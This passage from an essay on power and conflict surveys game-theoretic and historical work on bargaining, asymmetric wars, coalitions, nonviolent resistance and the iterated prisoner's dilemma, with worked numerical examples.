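Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, thinks the link between imbalance and war in Sechser's model is weak. The model assumes that the weaker state expects another confrontation more than the stronger one does, and that this disagreement grows with the imbalance. Debs sees no obvious reason why it should. Standard models suggest that the stronger state needs a reputation more, because it has more commitments to defend. During the Cold War, for example, American officials worried that if one country fell to communism, others would follow.

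This criticism seems fair, because the two states are estimating the chance of the same event. They might still disagree if the stronger state knew it had no further plans but could not prove it. But then the main cause of war would be a secret, and secrets can cause wars between equals too.

Debs also questions a more familiar argument. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* points out that a threat works only if the target believes it will be left alone if it complies. Greater power makes the threat more believable but the promise of restraint less believable, so powerful states need a reputation for restraint. The Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi, for instance, gave up his nuclear weapons programme after the American invasion of Iraq, and in 2011 NATO-backed rebels overthrew and killed him. North Korea's leader had reason to be wary when an American official later recommended the "Libya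 model" to his country.

In Debs's model, doubts about such promises change the terms of a deal without making war more likely. Suppose a weak state would accept 10 in each of two years. But accepting 10 in the first year would reveal that it is weak, and the stronger state would then offer only 5 in the second. Knowing this, the weak state holds out for 15 in the first year. The extra 5 the stronger state gives up in the first year is offset by the 5 it saves in the second, so it has no more reason to risk a war than before.

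An imbalance can still cause war in this model, for a different reason. If the stronger side does not know how well its opponent can fight, it may make a harsh offer because it hopes to crush the opponent in the first battle and never have to make another concession. The weaker side may refuse because it hopes to survive that battle and then get better terms from an enemy tired of fighting. Both sides can be optimistic even though they agree about who is stronger.

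Debs gives Ukraine as an example. In February 2022, most analysts expected a quick Russian victory, and Russia had about five times Ukraine's material capabilities by a widely used index. The attack on Kyiv failed, and the war was still going on two years later. Debs also applies the model to the war between Japan and the United States that began in 1941. These cases illustrate the logic well, but they do not show that unequal pairs of states fight more often than equal ones, because any list of wars leaves out the disputes that a strong state won without fighting.

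The same omission may explain a finding that a post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, reports but treats as implausible. In one collection of threats, states with less conventional military power relative to their opponents were more likely to make threats that succeeded. A strong state often gets its way without threatening anyone, so the threats it does make may go mainly to opponents that have already decided to resist. A weak state may make threats only when it has some unusual hold over its opponent. If so, the record of threats is weak evidence of how much strength is worth.

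### The jungle

Power should decide outcomes most completely when everyone knows who is stronger and the strong can take things without losing anything. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) analyses such a world. In Fearon's model, the stronger side's probability of winning, p, would be 1 and both sides' costs of war would be 0. The bargaining range then shrinks to a single point, at which the stronger side gets everything it wants.

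The agents in the jungle have a fixed order of strength. Each can take whatever it likes from anyone weaker, but can consume only a limited amount. A *jungle equilibrium* is an allocation in which no agent can make itself better off by taking something that a weaker agent holds or that nobody holds. The simplest way to find one is to let the strongest agent choose first, then the second strongest, and so on.

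Suppose Ana is stronger than Ben, who is stronger than Cora. There are three houses, and each of them can use only one. They value the houses as follows:

| | River house | Hill house | Wood house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Ben | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Cora | 3 | 1 | 8 |

Ana takes the river house. Ben wants it too but cannot take it from her, so he chooses the wood house. Cora gets the hill house, which she likes least.

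This allocation is *Pareto efficient*, which means that nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. Ana has her favourite house, so moving her would make her worse off. Ben has his preferred house of the other two, so Cora cannot do better without taking his. Piccione and Rubinstein prove a similar result for allocation by strength in a jungle where agents can divide the goods, under some technical conditions.

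Pareto efficiency is a limited standard, however. If Ana took the hill house, Ben could have the river house and Cora the wood house. The total value would rise from 15 to 27, and Ana would lose only 1, but even a small loss to her means the change is not a Pareto improvement. In an ordinary town, Ben and Cora could pay her to move, but in the jungle they would have nothing to offer because she would already have taken anything of theirs that she wanted.

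Efficiency does not depend on the strongest going first, either. If Cora chose first, then Ben and then Ana, Cora would get the wood house, Ben the river house and Ana the hill house, which is also efficient. Drawing lots for the order would work just as well, although in the jungle Ana would ignore the result if she lost. Trade can be efficient too. If Ana owned the hill house at first, Ben the wood house and Cora the river house, Ben and Cora would swap. Ana would have to keep the hill house, since neither of the others wants it.

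Piccione and Rubinstein intended this comparison with markets. Economists often praise markets for reaching efficient results from whatever wealth people start with, and the jungle does much the same from whatever strength they start with. Rubinstein says he is not recommending the jungle. He thinks the choice between the two systems depends on whether we want to reward the initial wealth or the initial strength.

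The result also depends on agents having limited wants. Ben gets a decent house because Ana has no use for a second one. If she wanted all three houses, she would take them, and the weaker agents would get nothing. Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge this and defend the limit on the grounds that people can consume only so much. That defence is less convincing for agents that want resources for status or influence, motives their model leaves out. The model also leaves out coalitions, so Ben and Cora cannot join forces to keep Ana away from the river.

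The houses in this example already exist, but the jungle becomes less efficient if somebody has to produce the goods. Suppose Cora could plant an orchard at a cost of 2 and grow fruit worth 6. If she expects Ana to take the fruit, she will not plant the orchard. Piccione and Rubinstein do consider production, but they treat it as a list of things that the whole society could make, which leaves out each agent's incentive to produce them. Piccione adds that a strong agent may produce what it wants in a way that needlessly leaves less for the others. Ana might heat her house with the only wood that Ben could use to repair his roof, even though peat would keep her just as warm.

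The model also takes each agent's strength as given. Rubinstein suggests that a jungle encourages people to become strong, which helps their society defend itself against invaders. He also says that when everyone knows who is stronger, the weak can hand over their goods without a fight. But if strength depends on weapons, Ben has a reason to buy some, because moving from the wood house to the river house would gain him 6. Ana then has to buy weapons to stay stronger than him. If each spends 3 and Ana remains stronger, they end up in the same houses as before, but each is 3 worse off than without the weapons, so the result is no longer efficient.

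## How weaker agents prevail in contests and coalitions

The jungle model fixes who is stronger before anyone acts. In *The Paradox of Power* (1991), the American economist Jack Hirshleifer instead let agents decide how much of their resources to put into fighting. In his model, poorer contenders often gain on richer ones because they have more reason to fight hard.

### The paradox of power

Hirshleifer's agents divide their resources between producing goods and fighting over them. A *contest function* is a formula that turns each side's fighting effort into its share of the prize, or into its chance of winning the whole prize. If the two sides put F1 and F2 into fighting, the first side's share is

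F1^m / (F1^m + F2^m).

The number m is the *decisiveness* of fighting. The lower m is, the more the outcome depends on luck rather than extra arms. A side with twice as many arms as its rival gets 59 per cent of the goods if m is 0.5, 67 per cent if m is 1, and 94 per cent if m is 4.

Suppose one side has 100 units of resources, the other has 60, and m is 1. Each unit a side does not put into fighting produces one unit of goods, and the two sides then contest all the goods. In equilibrium, each side puts 40 units into fighting. The richer side produces 60 units of goods and the poorer side produces 20, and each ends up with 40, half of the total.

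The richer side could arm more heavily, but it would end up with less. If it put 60 into fighting instead of 40, its share would rise from 50 to 60 per cent, but only 60 units of goods would be left to divide, so it would get 36 instead of 40. The poorer side faces the same trade-off and also puts 40 into fighting, although this takes two thirds of its resources. Caruso, in *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict*, quotes two of Hirshleifer's examples: the Vietnam war, and the poor nomads who preyed on rich cities and empires.

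The table shows the equilibrium when one side has 100 units of resources and the other has 30. The poorer side catches up, but it ends up with less than the 60 it would have had if both sides could have kept what they made without fighting. Fighting can leave it better off only if it starts much further behind and fighting is not too decisive.

| Decisiveness (m) | Richer side's arms | Poorer side's arms | Richer side ends with | Poorer side ends with |
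|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22 | 22 | 43 | 43 |
| 1 | 32 | 30 | 35 | 32 |
| 2 | 41 | 30 | 38 | 21 |
| 4 | 43 | 30 | 46 | 11 |

When m is 0.5, the poorer side gets 43 by raiding, compared with the 30 it could earn by honest work. When m is 1, it puts everything it has into fighting and almost catches up with the richer side. When m is 4, it again puts everything into fighting, but the richer side ends up with more than four times as much, a wider gap than at the start.

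*Economics of Conflict*, a survey of these models, gives the general rule that the two sides end up equal only while the ratio of their resources is below (2 + m)/m, where m measures how decisive the fighting is. That limit is 5 when m is 0.5, 3 when m is 1, and 1.5 when m is 4. Past the limit, the poorer side has nothing more to arm with. When weapons are more decisive, a smaller lead in resources is therefore enough to give the richer side an advantage. *The paradox and non-paradox of power for groups* (2014) models fighting both within and between groups. In that model, one group dies out once fighting between the groups is decisive enough.

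A poor agent also has to live on what the contest leaves it. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, concluded that a world without authority lasts only if fighting is not too decisive and incomes stay above the minimum agents need to survive. An agent that needs an income of 35 would not survive a contest that left it with 32, even if the shares were nearly equal.

*Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) tested the paradox in 24 laboratory experiments with 279 people, and the results broadly agreed with the theory. Applying the paradox to wars is much harder. The survey reported no known estimates of contest functions from real conflicts, so nobody could say which row of the table a given war belonged in. The formula may also need a term for position. If a defender's arms count for four times as much as an attacker's and m is 1, the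 defender has even odds against an attacker with four times its arms.

The equal split also depends on total output being the sum of what each side produces. If each side's contribution makes the other's more productive, as when one has the land and the other the labour, the side with more resources can win a larger share. The same is true if the agents dislike risk.

A defender of the argument for power can fairly reply that the contest function assumes fighting effort decides who gets what, so the model cannot show otherwise. Being good at production can even be a handicap. Suppose two sides have equal resources, m is 1, and one of them produces four times as much from each unit. The less productive side gives up less output by arming, so it arms twice as heavily and takes two thirds of everything the two produce. The survey connects this with the kings and knights who, for much of history,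 lived better than the people who fed them. Hirshleifer's result is therefore a problem for anyone who measures power by wealth, but not for anyone who counts only weapons.

### The three-way duel

When a third party is present, a weak agent may do better by not fighting. Futility Closet (2010), a website of historical curiosities and puzzles, gives the example of three people with pistols. Red hits his target one time in three, Black hits two times in three, and Gray never misses. They take turns shooting in that order until only one is alive. Red's best opening move is to fire into the air.

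If Red hit Black, Gray would shoot Red next. If Red hit Gray, Black would fire next and would have a 6/7 chance of winning. So Red wastes his shot, and Black fires at Gray, who would otherwise shoot him. Two times in three, Black hits, and Red then has the first shot in a duel with Black, which he wins with probability 3/7. One time in three, Black misses, Gray shoots Black, and Red gets a single shot at Gray. Red's chance of surviving is therefore

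2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63.

Red's chance of surviving is about 40 per cent, compared with about 38 per cent (24/63) for Black and about 22 per cent (14/63) for Gray. Red's chance would have been 31 per cent if he had aimed his first shot at Gray, and 26 per cent if he had aimed it at Black.

Red's advantage depends on his enemies being unable to trust each other. After Red has fired into the air, Black and Gray could agree to get rid of him first. Black would hold his fire, Gray would shoot Red, and Black would then have the first shot at Gray. Black's chance of surviving would rise from 38 to 67 per cent and Gray's from 22 to 33 per cent. But when Gray's turn came, he would do better to shoot Black and face Red, who hits only one shot in three. This commitment problem, like those that prevent states from making peace, protects the weakest party here.

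The stronger shooters in a three-way duel can sometimes overcome their disadvantage. If everyone loses once all three have held their fire in succession, two good shots who move before the weakest may both wait, so that he has to shoot. The strongest is then the most likely to win.

Red must also shoot fairly well. If he hit only one time in ten, he would survive about 13 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for Black and 30 per cent for Gray. If he stays out of the fight, one of his enemies will eliminate the other, but he still has to beat the survivor.

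The firing order matters too. Amengual and Toral's *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* considers a version in which the next shooter is chosen at random. Each player does best to aim at the stronger of the other two. With accuracies of 100, 80 and 50 per cent, the weakest player survives 36 per cent of the time, the middle one 35 per cent and the strongest 29 per cent. If everyone picked targets at random instead, the strongest player would be the most likely to survive, so his skill hurts him only because the others can see it and target him.

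But the weakest player is not usually the favourite. Amengual and Toral found that, across all combinations of accuracies in which one player never misses, this player was the favourite in more of them than either of the others. They also calculated that the best shots would win a league made up of every possible trio from a large population, but when the weakest member of each trio fired first and the strongest last, the winners were most often players with an accuracy of about 55 per cent.

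An agent that expects a three-way contest might choose not to become too strong. In Ferguson's *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*, three players choose their accuracies in turn, with no two allowed the same, and then duel by shooting in random order. The first player chooses 50 per cent, the second 100 per cent, and the third slightly less than 50. The third has the best chance of surviving, at 5/12, while the second, who never misses, has 1/3. The biologist Archetti (2011) has proposed that fights among three or more animals may help explain why natural selection does not remove weaker types from a population.

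### Combining against the strongest

Red survives because his two rivals cannot combine. Weak agents can also combine against a strong one, and Hobbes thought this made human beings roughly equal by nature. In *Leviathan* (1651), he says that the weakest man is strong enough to kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others who are in the same danger. He thinks people are even more equal in intelligence, and jokes that the best sign of this is that everybody is content with his share.

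Hobbes thought this equality led to conflict. People who are equally able to kill each other have equal hopes of getting what they want, so they quarrel, and no one is strong enough to feel safe. His argument counts against the idea that one person could dominate the rest by strength alone, but it gives no reason to think that the weak will live well.

In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm surveyed descriptions of several dozen small societies, many of them foragers and most without strong chiefs. He argued that they stayed equal because the rank and file deliberately used their combined strength to keep would-be leaders down. They began by criticising and mocking a man who gave orders. If he continued, they ignored him or moved away, and in extreme cases they killed him. Boehm called this a *reverse dominance hierarchy*, because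 the group dominates the individuals who would otherwise dominate it.

The anthropologist Richard Lee, who worked among the !Kung of the Kalahari, reported that a community agreed to ambush a man named /Twi, who had killed several people. The men shot him with poisoned arrows until, as one of them put it, he looked like a porcupine. After he died, the men and women all stabbed his body with spears so that everyone shared responsibility.

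Boehm relied on what visitors chose to write down, often about peoples already living under colonial governments, so his evidence is an uncertain guide to how humans lived before states. Many men who refused to take orders from other men still gave orders to women. A band of thirty people can also resist a bully more easily than a larger group can resist a ruler with a granary and paid guards. In the band, everyone knows who the bully is, a poisoned arrow works as well on a large man as on a small one, and an unhappy family can leave.

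A group can also restrain the wrong person. The same methods work against a harmless eccentric or a woman whose neighbours believe she is a witch.

### Balancing among states

Many realists expect states to arm themselves and form alliances against any state that threatens to dominate them, rather as /Twi's neighbours united against him. This is the theory of the *balance of power*. In modern Europe, for example, coalitions defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler.

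In *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History*, William Wohlforth, Richard Little and colleagues (2007) presented eight case studies of systems of states that were earlier than modern Europe's or separate from it. The cases covered more than 2,000 years and showed no general tendency towards a balance of power. Sometimes several powers held each other in check for a long time, but in other cases one state conquered or dominated the rest. Qin, one of the warring states of ancient China, had conquered all its major rivals by 221 BC, although together they had once been much stronger.

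Such failures happen partly because each ally would like the others to do the fighting. Suppose five small kingdoms face a common enemy. A kingdom that sends an army loses 3 points, but its army gives all five kingdoms, itself included, 2 points each in added safety. If all five send an army, each gains 10 and loses 3. But whatever the others do, a kingdom that keeps its army at home saves 3 and gives up only 2. If all of them reason this way, nobody sends an army and the enemy can conquer them one at a time.

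The threatened states may also disagree about which neighbour is the real danger, and a conqueror can buy some of them off. Wohlforth and his colleagues thought expansion often stopped for other reasons, such as the difficulty of governing conquered land or the arrival of new states from outside the region.

Eight case studies cannot establish how often balancing works, especially since scholars can disagree about which states belonged to a system and when one of them dominated it. But a few long periods of domination are enough to cast doubt on the theory's boldest claim, that balances of power regularly form. Alliances do not always restrain the strong, either. Baliga and Sjöström point out that defensive alliances can balance aggression, but offensive ones make war more likely. Two strong states can combine to divide up a weak one.

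### Which coalitions last

Even a winning coalition may not last. In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2008) ask which groups can hold power when nobody can enforce a promise. In their model, any group with more than half of the total power can get rid of everyone else, and some of its members may then do the same to the rest. A group is stable if it contains no smaller stable group with more than half of its power.

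Suppose Ann has a power of 3, Bob has 4 and Carl has 5. Any two of them could throw out the third. But if Bob and Carl threw out Ann, Carl would have more than half of the remaining power and could then throw out Bob. Bob therefore needs Ann to stay, and he refuses. The weaker member of any other pair would refuse for the same reason, so all three stay.

If Dora joins them with a power of 10, the other three get rid of her. They have 12 between them, and they know they can live together once she has gone. None of them will side with her instead, because she would have a majority in any group with only one or two of them, and would then have no further use for her partners. She loses everything, although she is twice as strong as anyone else. If her power were 13, she would have more than half of the total and could rule alone.

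This helps explain why weak agents are sometimes secure and why strong ones sometimes fall suddenly. But the security is fragile, because Carl could throw out Ann and Bob together if his power rose from 5 to 8. The model also assumes that the larger force always wins without losses and that its victims never return. Members of a real junta have to consider that a coup may fail, or that a purge may leave them too weak to deal with a foreign enemy.

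### Whether a coalition is might

Defenders of the argument for power can object that a coalition is a form of might. Together, the foragers who killed /Twi were stronger than he was, and Ann, Bob and Carl have more power than Dora. Socrates made a similar point when he got Callicles to agree that the many are stronger than the one. On this view, the stronger side got its way in each case, and the only mistake was to compare the strength of individuals instead of sides.

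This is correct but incomplete. Coalitions show that the strongest individual doesn't always get his way, but they leave open whether the strongest coalition does. Someone who could count dependable allies in advance would have predicted what happened to /Twi.

But the reply is a large concession. If coalitions decide outcomes, predicting an outcome requires predicting who will join whom, and the agents' individual strengths are often not enough to do that. When any two of three agents can beat the third, three different pairs could win. Which pair forms may depend on the members' aims, an old grudge, or a reputation for keeping promises.

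In other cases, the agents' separate strengths do predict the outcome, but not the one the slogan suggests. The strengths 3, 4, 5 and 10 are enough to show that Dora, the most powerful agent, will lose. Power determines who rules in that example, and Dora gets nothing. So power can decide what each agent gets even where the outcome reading is false of every contest that matters to Dora.

Coalitions also limit how members can use their power against each other. Carl is stronger than Ann but cannot safely turn on her, because doing so would frighten Bob. If a group depends on its weaker members, the stronger ones have to leave them enough to make staying worthwhile.

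### Small wars

Weaker sides also win without a coalition that would make them stronger on paper. Maoz (2011), in *Power, Capabilities, and Paradoxical Conflict Outcomes*, considers it well established that militarily superior states sometimes lose wars to inferior ones. He distinguishes control over resources from control over outcomes.

The best-known explanation of how weaker sides win wars comes from Andrew Mack's *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975). Mack compared several wars between local movements and distant powers, including France's wars in Indochina and Algeria and the American war in Vietnam. The weaker side could not invade the stronger side's homeland or, in most cases, destroy its army. It won by prolonging the war until the stronger side lost the political will to continue.

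Mack traced this to a difference in what was at stake. The insurgents were fighting for their country and often for their lives, so they put everything into the war. The great power was less determined because its survival was never in question. Its citizens asked why their sons were dying, and its politicians had other things to spend the money on.

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001) doubted that the difference in stakes in Mack's theory is enough to explain why weak sides win. Great powers have often treated small wars as vital. The theory also cannot easily explain why weak sides lose most of the time, since the difference in stakes is present in most of these wars.

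Arreguín-Toft studied about 200 wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side had at least ten times the other's material power, which he measured by multiplying the size of its armed forces by its population. The stronger side won about 70 per cent of them, but its success rate fell from nearly nine in ten in the first half of the nineteenth century to less than half after 1950.

He explained the results by the strategies the two sides used. A side fights *directly* if it attacks or defends against the enemy's armed forces in conventional battles. It fights *indirectly* if it wages guerrilla war or attacks civilians to break the enemy's will. When both sides took the same approach, the stronger side won about three quarters of the time. When they took opposite approaches, the weaker side won more than 60 per cent of the time. Guerrillas can spend years avoiding an army that is looking for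 a battle.

There are several reasons to be careful with these figures:

- They compare whole countries, not the forces that each side sent. A great power may have ten times its opponent's soldiers at home but only a modest advantage in the jungle where the fighting takes place.
- They leave out outside help. Jeffrey Record (2007), in *Beating Goliath*, argues that successful insurgents have usually had foreign support. North Vietnam, for instance, had the backing of China and the Soviet Union. Some of these victories therefore belong under coalitions.
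- A war can last ten years and go through several strategies, but the comparison gives each side one main strategy. A side that is already winning may also find it easier to choose how to fight.
- The result depends on how one counts a stalemate. If the stronger side wanted to conquer a province and failed, that looks like a defeat, even if the weaker side failed to drive it out completely.

Like other lists of wars, this one omits cases where weak states gave in to demands without fighting, so the stronger side may get its way far more often than 70 per cent of the time. Even so, a side with ten times its opponent's material power lost or failed in nearly a third of these wars, which is too often to dismiss as a fluke.

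### Strength and resolve

*Resolve* is how much an agent will put up with to get what it wants. In Fearon's model, more resolve means a lower cost of war. About 58,000 American soldiers died in the Vietnam war, roughly 0.03 per cent of the US population. By most estimates, more than a million Vietnamese died. The United States had enough soldiers and money to fight for decades more, but its voters and leaders stopped thinking the war was worth it.

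One could call resolve a form of strength, since it helps an agent win, but observers can't count it before a war as they can count ships. Governments often misjudge the resolve of their own people, let alone the enemy's. Resolve also depends on what the war is about. The Vietnamese would hardly have made the same sacrifices to conquer a distant island, and the American public would have been much more determined to fight an enemy that had landed in California.

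For this reason, victories through resolve tend to be limited. The weaker side keeps or recovers something it values more than its opponent does, and the opponent withdraws. France left Algeria in 1962 but remained rich, secure and nuclear-armed. The United States was the only superpower sixteen years after Saigon fell in 1975. The Soviet Union collapsed less than three years after it left Afghanistan, but it had many other troubles.

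A strong state that survives its defeat can try again. Russia withdrew from Chechnya in 1996 after losing a war to a far smaller opponent. It returned in 1999, took the capital within months and eventually regained control of the territory. The weaker side risks much more because it may not survive a single defeat. Even if the Melians had held out for a year and worn down the besiegers, Athens could have attacked again the following summer, and the Melians would have had to hold out again to survive.

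### Refusing to obey

An unarmed population may have an advantage that guerrillas lack, because its ruler needs people from it to collect taxes, drive trains and carry out orders to shoot. In the Philippines in February 1986, President Ferdinand Marcos claimed victory in an election that many people thought he had stolen. When his defence minister and a leading general turned against him, huge crowds blocked the road to their camps. The soldiers Marcos sent would not drive their tanks over nuns and families, and within four days he had left the country.

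In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. They counted a campaign as successful only if its aim was fully met and the campaign had clearly contributed to that result. By this standard, 53 per cent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones.

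Their explanation is that nonviolent campaigns attract more people. The average one had over 200,000 active participants, about four times as many as the average violent campaign. A grandmother can join a boycott but probably would not join a guerrilla band. Large and varied crowds are also more likely to include relatives of police and soldiers, which gives the police and soldiers a reason to disobey orders.

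Critics have questioned the comparison. Campaigns had to reach a certain size to be included, so a protest that the police broke up on its first afternoon doesn't count as a failure. People may also choose peaceful methods where they expect the government to give way, and take up arms where peaceful protest has failed. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to allow for differences between regimes, but no statistical method can fully correct for what the protesters knew about their government. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley (2018) also point out in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* that people in many supposedly nonviolent campaigns rioted.

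Nonviolent campaigns have since become less successful. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, found that they succeeded about 65 per cent of the time in the 1990s but less than 34 per cent after 2010. Violent campaigns did even worse, at about 8 per cent. According to Chenoweth, recent nonviolent campaigns had drawn a smaller share of the population and relied more on street marches and less on strikes, though strikes hurt governments more. Governments had also got better at dividing movements and watching their members online. If that is right, some earlier victories depended on rulers who did not yet know how to respond.

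## Repeated dealings and conventions

A ruler who puts down one uprising may face another, and most rivals expect to deal with each other again. That prospect could make a strong agent gentler, because it may suffer later for taking too much today. It could also make the agent harsher, because a rival it badly weakens now will be less of a threat for years. Game theorists have mostly studied the question with one simple game.

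### The prisoner's dilemma

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will do. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Two villages that can either raid each other's herds or leave them alone are in roughly this position. Each village does better by raiding, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other leaves its herds alone, and 1 instead of 0 if the other raids. If they face this choice only once, two selfish villages both raid and get 1 each, although both could have had 3.

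Playing a fixed number of rounds doesn't help the two villages cooperate. Both will raid in the last round whatever happens before it, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before that, and so on back to the first. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that cooperation becomes feasible only when the players cannot tell how long the game will last.

Suppose, then, that the game has no known end, and write d for the discount factor. Each village leaves the other alone until the other raids, and after that it raids for ever. Lasting peace is worth 3/(1 − d) to a village. Breaking it brings 5 once and 1 in every later round. Keeping the peace is at least as good when

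3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, so d must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. With a factor of 0.9, peace is worth 30 and breaking it is worth 14. With a factor of 0.3, peace is worth about 4.3 and breaking it about 5.4. The chance that the relationship will end lowers the factor further. A village with a factor of 0.9 but only an even chance of another round should use 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and it will raid because that is below 0.5.

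So a long horizon can make restraint worthwhile, but it does not guarantee it. Constant raiding is also an equilibrium, however patient the villages are. If each village expects the other to raid every time, neither gains by being the only one to stop.

### What the folk theorem allows

The general result is the *folk theorem*, so named because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. If the players are patient enough, almost any division of the payoffs can be the average result of an equilibrium, as long as the players' actions can produce that division and each player gets more than it could if the others tried to minimize its payoff.

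Many of these divisions are unfair. Suppose two equally strong villages, East and West, keep the peace in odd rounds, while in even rounds East raids and West lets it. East then averages 4 and West 1.5. If any departure from this pattern leads to permanent raiding, neither village gains by departing as long as the discount factor is at least about 0.85. The reverse arrangement, with West as the raider, is just as stable, and the villages' power doesn't explain which of the two they end up with.

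The theorem's second condition makes power matter, though people who cite the theorem as good news for cooperation tend to neglect it. West can always get at least 1 by raiding in every round, so no equilibrium can hold West's average payoff below 1. Suppose East acquires a cannon and can hold West to −2 a round, whatever West does. If East raids every round and West never resists, West gets 0. West would do better to raid back if East had no cannon, but a patient West may now submit because 0 is better than −2.

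The cannon lowers West's minimum share, but West can still get more than that minimum. It is still an equilibrium for the villages to leave each other alone and get 3 each. As with Fearon's bargaining range, power limits the possible outcomes but does not determine which one occurs.

### Tit-for-tat

In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to send him computer programs to play it. Each of the 14 entries played 200 rounds against every other, against a copy of itself and against a program that chose at random. The winner was the simplest, *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 63 programs and matches of unknown length, which tit-for-tat also won.

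A program that plays tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent in a match, because it defects only after the opponent has. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, ranked the programs in the first tournament by wins instead of points, and tit-for-tat came last with none. It had the highest point total without beating any rival because it scored well with cooperative programs, while more aggressive programs often lowered each other's scores.

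Rapoport and colleagues also tried a different format, with three groups of five programs and a final between the group winners. Across all 756,756 ways of drawing the groups, tit-for-tat won only 11 per cent of the time, and the original runner-up won 30 per cent. But the eight programs that were never the first to defect together won 99.7 per cent of the time. The tournament is therefore better evidence for not defecting first than for tit-for-tat in particular.

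For *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving 1980s code working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63 per cent of the runs. Otto Borufsen's entry, a more elaborate relative with ways to end feuds and give up on hopeless opponents, won 31 per cent. The field suited both strategies, since the entrants knew what had won before and their programs cooperated about 75 per cent of the time. When Knight and colleagues enlarged the field to 272 strategies, Borufsen's was the best of the originals, in 16th place. Most of the strategies above it came from automated training and appeared to succeed partly by exploiting weaker ones.

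In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all conditions. Axelrod had advised players not to envy their opponents or be too clever, but Glynatsi and colleagues recommend being "a little bit envious" and think cleverness is fine. They agree with his advice not to defect first, at least when matches are long or mistakes are rare.

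### Mistakes and forgiveness

Mistakes are tit-for-tat's main weakness. Suppose two players both use it and one defects by accident. The other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates for that, and they keep taking turns defecting, averaging 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A second accident may leave them both defecting. If accidents are rare but keep happening, the pair eventually spends a quarter of its time in each of the four possible outcomes and averages 2.25, the same as if both players chose their moves by tossing coins. When Knight and colleagues made 1 per cent of moves go wrong, tit-for-tat fell from first place in Axelrod's field to below Borufsen's program.

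A player of *generous tit-for-tat* forgives some defections. The payoffs determine how many it can forgive without making defection worthwhile. A patient opponent who defects once gains 2 immediately, by getting 5 instead of 3. If the player retaliates, the opponent loses 3 in the next round, by getting 0 instead of 3. The opponent therefore gains nothing by defecting unless the player forgives more than a third of defections. When Knight and colleagues added a set of well-known strategies to the original field, a version that forgives a third of the time came third, one place above ordinary tit-for-tat, and another generous strategy came first.

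### Extortion

A player can also use the other's wish for cooperation against him. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered rules that let one player force an unequal split on another who has exactly the same moves and payoffs. Such a rule gives the chance that she cooperates after each possible result of the previous round. In one of their examples, the chances are:

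- 11/13 after both cooperated
- 1/2 after she cooperated and he defected
- 7/26 after she defected and he cooperated
- 0 after both defected.

Whatever he does over a long match, this makes her average gain above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 three times as large as his, so he can raise his own score only by raising hers three times as much. He does best to cooperate in every round. She then cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds on average, which gives him 21/11 (about 1.91) per round and her 41/11 (about 3.73), whereas mutual cooperation would give each of them 3. Remembering more of the past does not help him.

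There is a limit to how much she can demand, because if she claims a much larger multiple, his best score falls towards 1 and he no longer has much reason to cooperate.

The method works on an opponent who keeps adjusting his behaviour to raise his own score without asking why she behaves as she does. If he understands that she chose her rule and could change it, he can refuse to cooperate, lowering both their scores, until she offers better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to a game in which one person proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. But they add that if she has fixed her rule and "gone to lunch", resisting won't help him. Her advantage then comes from being unable to give way, as Schelling described, and doesn't require superior force.

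People sometimes resist extortion. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) paired volunteers with either an extortionate or a generous player. The extortioners outscored every human they met but earned less than the generous players did, because the volunteers refused to cooperate fully with them. This refusal reduced the volunteers' own earnings, but it reduced the extortioners' earnings more. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) report the opposite result in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, and *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* finds that a bonus for being more competitive favours extortioners.

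### Why generosity can replace it

An extortioner who prospers will attract imitators, and two extortioners who meet earn only 1 each. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied this in a population whose members all play each other and tend to copy whoever does better. Their payoffs were slightly different: a player who helps loses 1, and the other player gains 3. When they started simulated populations of 100 with extortionate strategies, generous strategies took over.

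Here a generous player is one who either receives the full reward of cooperation, as her partner does, or receives less than he does. She therefore scores lower than every defector she meets, but she scores well with other generous players, and in a large population those scores matter more.

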